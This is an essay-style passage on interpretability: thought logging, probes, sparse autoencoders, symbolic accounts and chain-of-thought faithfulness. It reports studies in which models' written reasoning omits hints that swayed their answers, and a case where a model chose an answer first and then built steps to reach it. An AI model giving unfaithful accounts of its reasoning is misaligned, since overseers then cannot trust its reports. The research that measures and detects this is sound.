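Researchers who study larger models often want to know what a model takes to be true, what it is trying to achieve, and why it gave a particular answer. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that this means finding the model's propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing that something is so. A list of active concepts is not enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Researchers also need to know the model's attitude to the proposition, since a model that represents a war might believe that one has started or have one as its goal.

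Chalmers proposes a long-term project called thought logging, in which a second system examines a model's weights and activations and lists the model's attitudes as they change. In his example, a log for a chess program might record the goal of winning, a credence (degree of belief) of 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and then the move itself. No log could be complete, since anything that believes p arguably also believes "p or q" for every q, so he suggests recording only the attitudes that are active or important.

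He reviews four methods that might contribute to such a log. One is causal tracing, which Meng and colleagues applied to the language model GPT-J in 2022. They disrupted its activations for "the Eiffel Tower" so that it no longer placed the tower in Paris, then restored the original activations in different layers to find which layers mattered. By adjusting one of the middle layers, they made the model place the tower in Rome, and it then advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly there. But other researchers found that the edited model didn't complete "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". The edit had some of the effects that a change of belief about the tower should have, but not others, so it is unclear which belief a log should record.

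Researchers must train a separate probe for each proposition. Feng and colleagues partly avoided this in 2024 by using one probe for names, one for countries, and another to detect which name went with which country. Together, these could produce statements such as "Greg lives in Italy". Sparse autoencoders don't need a list of propositions. One that Anthropic trained on Claude 3 Sonnet had 34 million features, with only about 100 active at a time. But slightly fewer than half of the features could be interpreted, and a list of active concepts doesn't show how the model combines them into propositions. The fourth method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out, which is already in sentences but may not match what happens inside the model. Chalmers adds that existing methods are better at finding beliefs than goals or credences, and he expects the whole project to take decades.

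He would also like logs to record reasons by linking two attitudes whenever the earlier one plays a substantial role in forming the later one. Such links could support the claim that a model answered because of its premises only if "role" means more than causal influence. If Inspector Clouseau's belief about the train made him anxious, and the anxiety led him to his conclusion, the belief would have played a substantial role without being his reason. A log should link two attitudes only when changing the content of the earlier one changes the later one in the way the new content justifies.

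None of this assumes that a model thinks in sentences. Chalmers says that his project does not require a language of thought, and he includes map-like representations among the states that a log could describe. The entries in a log are sentences, but a doctor can write "temperature 39" in a patient's notes without supposing that the patient contains numerals. The choice of language for the log need not matter either. Anthropic reports that when researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in several languages, the same core features for smallness and opposites were active each time. This doesn't count against a language of thought, since people who speak different languages could share one.

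Sentences may still be a clumsy way to record some states. A map of ten towns fixes 45 distances between pairs, and a log would need 45 entries to state them. Moving one town on the map would change nine entries. The log could be accurate at every moment and still not show that all nine depended on that one town's position.

It can also be hard to decide what to put in a log, because different combinations of beliefs and goals can predict the same behaviour, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out. A model that only converses gives observers few actions to compare with its statements, so if it contradicts itself, they may have no way to tell which statement it believes. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) nevertheless find it useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs, and find that the outputs of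 more capable models are generally easier to predict from an inferred belief. As with Dennett's intentional stance, this predictive success justifies talking about a model's beliefs but does not show which internal states produced an answer.

### Symbols as a description of the problem

In *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) propose keeping symbolic theories but using them for a different purpose. Psychologists once inferred that the mind processes symbols from human abilities such as combining familiar ideas in new ways, producing new sentences and learning from a few examples. Neural networks now have these abilities too, to a considerable degree. In one study, about 67 per cent of the sentences that GPT-2 generated had a syntactic structure found nowhere in its training data. Griffiths and colleagues conclude that these abilities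 are no longer evidence that people process symbols.

But the networks acquired these abilities from language, computer code and mathematics, which are symbolic systems. Griffiths and colleagues therefore propose that grammar and logic describe the problem a mind or network has to solve, at Marr's computational level, and that numerical processes in the network produce an approximate solution. They borrow Marr's comparison with birds, in which aerodynamics explains why birds can fly, and feathers, muscles and bones explain how.

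This proposal shouldn't satisfy anyone who wants to find the rationale in the system. Logic describes the problems in Bechtel's experiment equally well whether his network used "not A" or always copied the second half of an "or" statement. The proposal gives symbolic systems much the same role as the person who compiled the lookup adder's table. They supplied the correct answers, so they help explain why training favoured a network that gives those answers.

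The proposal doesn't rule out a rationale in the network either. A list of stored sentences couldn't account for the new ones GPT-2 produced, so something in the network must apply to cases nobody supplied. Griffiths and colleagues call for more research into what that is, and leave open whether networks implement symbolic systems, work in some quite different way or do something in between. The evidence they cite is mixed. Researchers have found a circuit that completes "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Small changes in syntax can break it, which is evidence that it isn't general, but some circuits reappear in other tasks and languages.

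### Does interpolation rule out inference?

Le Mouël, Courtillot and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical. In a philosophical history of probability theory, they argue that networks only interpolate, or estimate values between known examples, and that "interpolation does not constitute inference".

Le Mouël and colleagues start their argument from geometry. Many networks are built from units that output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into regions with flat sides, and within each region its output is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Training adjusts the regions and the sums to fit the data. Le Mouël and colleagues object that this process does not involve stating a hypothesis, comparing it with an alternative or revising it in light of evidence. They limit the claim to the networks scientists now use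 for prediction, and leave aside whether an artificial system could ever understand anything.

They also trained a network with a form of memory to predict the motion of a simulated oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring pushed by an outside force. The network predicted the motion accurately while the force kept a steady rhythm. Then the strength and frequency of the force changed, and the network had to continue from its own earlier predictions. Its new predictions drifted away from the true motion, although the equation for the oscillator stayed the same. Le Mouël and colleagues conclude that the network had learned the regularities of one set of conditions but not the mechanism behind them.

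They are right that accuracy under the training conditions is weak evidence of inference. Copying the second half of the first premise also gave accurate answers until Bechtel changed the order. But their experiment is less decisive about what the network had learned. If it received only past positions of the weight, it had no information about the new force, and a physicist who knew the equation but not the force would also have made bad predictions.

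The argument from geometry fails because a network can divide up its inputs in this way and still follow the relation that makes an answer correct. For example, the pair of units that detects sameness subtracts each of two numbers from the other. This network has only two regions, with a simple sum in each, but it correctly distinguishes 1,000,000 from 1,000,001 even if its training included no number above 10.

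Le Mouël and colleagues also appeal to a theorem that a large enough network can match any continuous function to any desired accuracy within a bounded range. They take it to imply that a network has learned nothing about the function outside that range. The theorem gives no guarantee there, but some networks may still match the function.

A narrower version of their complaint is correct. Scientists have to state their hypotheses and uncertainties so that others can criticise them, and a network's prediction alone contains neither. Researchers who use networks should therefore state both themselves, whether or not the networks make inferences.

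### Reasoning on paper

Bechtel thought that logical reasoning may well need sentences, but that the sentences could be outside the reasoner. To multiply 343 by 822, most people write one number above the other, multiply 2 by 3, write down 6, and go on to 2 times 4. Each step needs only a remembered product, because the earlier results are on the page and their positions show what to do next. He compared this with a Turing machine, a simple device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, and suggested that only the device has to be in the head. The syntax belongs to the language on the page, and the network has to learn to respond to it without copying its structure internally.

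Today's reasoning models similarly write out a series of steps, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, and each new word depends on the text so far. But Bechtel always put the correct line on the page, whatever his network had produced, whereas a reasoning model continues from its own lines, including any mistakes. If it had an independent 82 per cent chance of getting each step right, it would complete only 45 per cent of four-step proofs without an error.

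A network that writes out its steps still needs a rationale inside it. Carroll's Tortoise had every premise in writing and still needed something to take him from the premises to the conclusion. But written steps are easy to test, because anyone can edit them. If someone changes a written 54 to 64 partway through 27 × 32 and the model then answers 874 instead of 864, it was using the written number. If it still answers 864, it either ignored the number or corrected it. Lanham and colleagues ran experiments of this kind on Claude models in 2023, cutting the reasoning short or inserting mistakes. Young reports that the answers' dependence on the written steps varied substantially between tasks.

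A writer may also make up a reason after reaching the conclusion. When Bechtel taught logic, students would ask why he had derived F instead of B from "B and F", and he would describe a strategy. He strongly suspected that he was making these strategies up, because he usually saw at once what to do and didn't always follow them. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* describes a math problem on which Claude settled on the final number first and then found steps that led to it. Even if each step were valid, those steps would not have been its reasons for choosing that number.

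Researchers can test how often a model's stated reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They ask a multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer, and keep the cases in which the hint changed the answer. Then they check whether the model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. In a 2025 study by Chen and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek-R1's in 39 per cent.

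Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These figures are rough, because three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. Young suggests that the models suppress the acknowledgement, but final answers are usually shorter than the reasoning and leave out much else too.

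In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin found that probes on a model's activations, applied before it had written anything, predicted whether it would use a hint as well as a language model that read all the reasoning afterwards. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) mentions another study, in which probes showed that models had settled on an answer early but kept writing out their reasoning. Such results make it less likely that the later text affected the answer, but they don't rule it out, because a different line of reasoning might still have changed the answer.

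The hint tests measure how often a model's written reasoning leaves out a hint that influenced its answer, not how often the reasons it does write down contribute to that answer. A student who has glanced at a neighbour's answer may still work through the problem, and the working may affect what the student finally writes. So if 39.7 per cent of the reasoning texts mention the hint, the other 60.3 per cent leave out something that influenced the answer, but they may still have influenced it themselves.

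### What a report on a network may say

A researcher who reports on a network can match the wording to the evidence.

| Evidence | What the report may say |
|---|---|
| The model answers new problems correctly | It usually gives warranted answers to problems of this kind |
| Training records show what it rewarded and how people chose the targets | Training favoured answers of this kind, and most of them were warranted |
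| A probe works on new content | An observer can read this premise from the activations |
| Changing a state changes the answer | This state helps to produce the answer |
| Changing a state produces the answer that the new premise warrants, even with new content | The model gives such answers partly because of this premise |
| The model writes down a reason | The model wrote this reason |
| Editing a written reason changes the answer as the new reason warrants | The model used this written reason |

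For Bechtel's network, we could make the statements about correct answers and training. We could not claim that the network wrote B because A was false, since that would require evidence that it would have written A if B had been denied instead.

The experiment that swapped "spider" for "ant" supports the stronger claim that Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8 partly because it had identified the animal as a spider. A general claim about its two-step reasoning should state the success rate and the subject matter, because similar swaps worked much better for countries than for number words.
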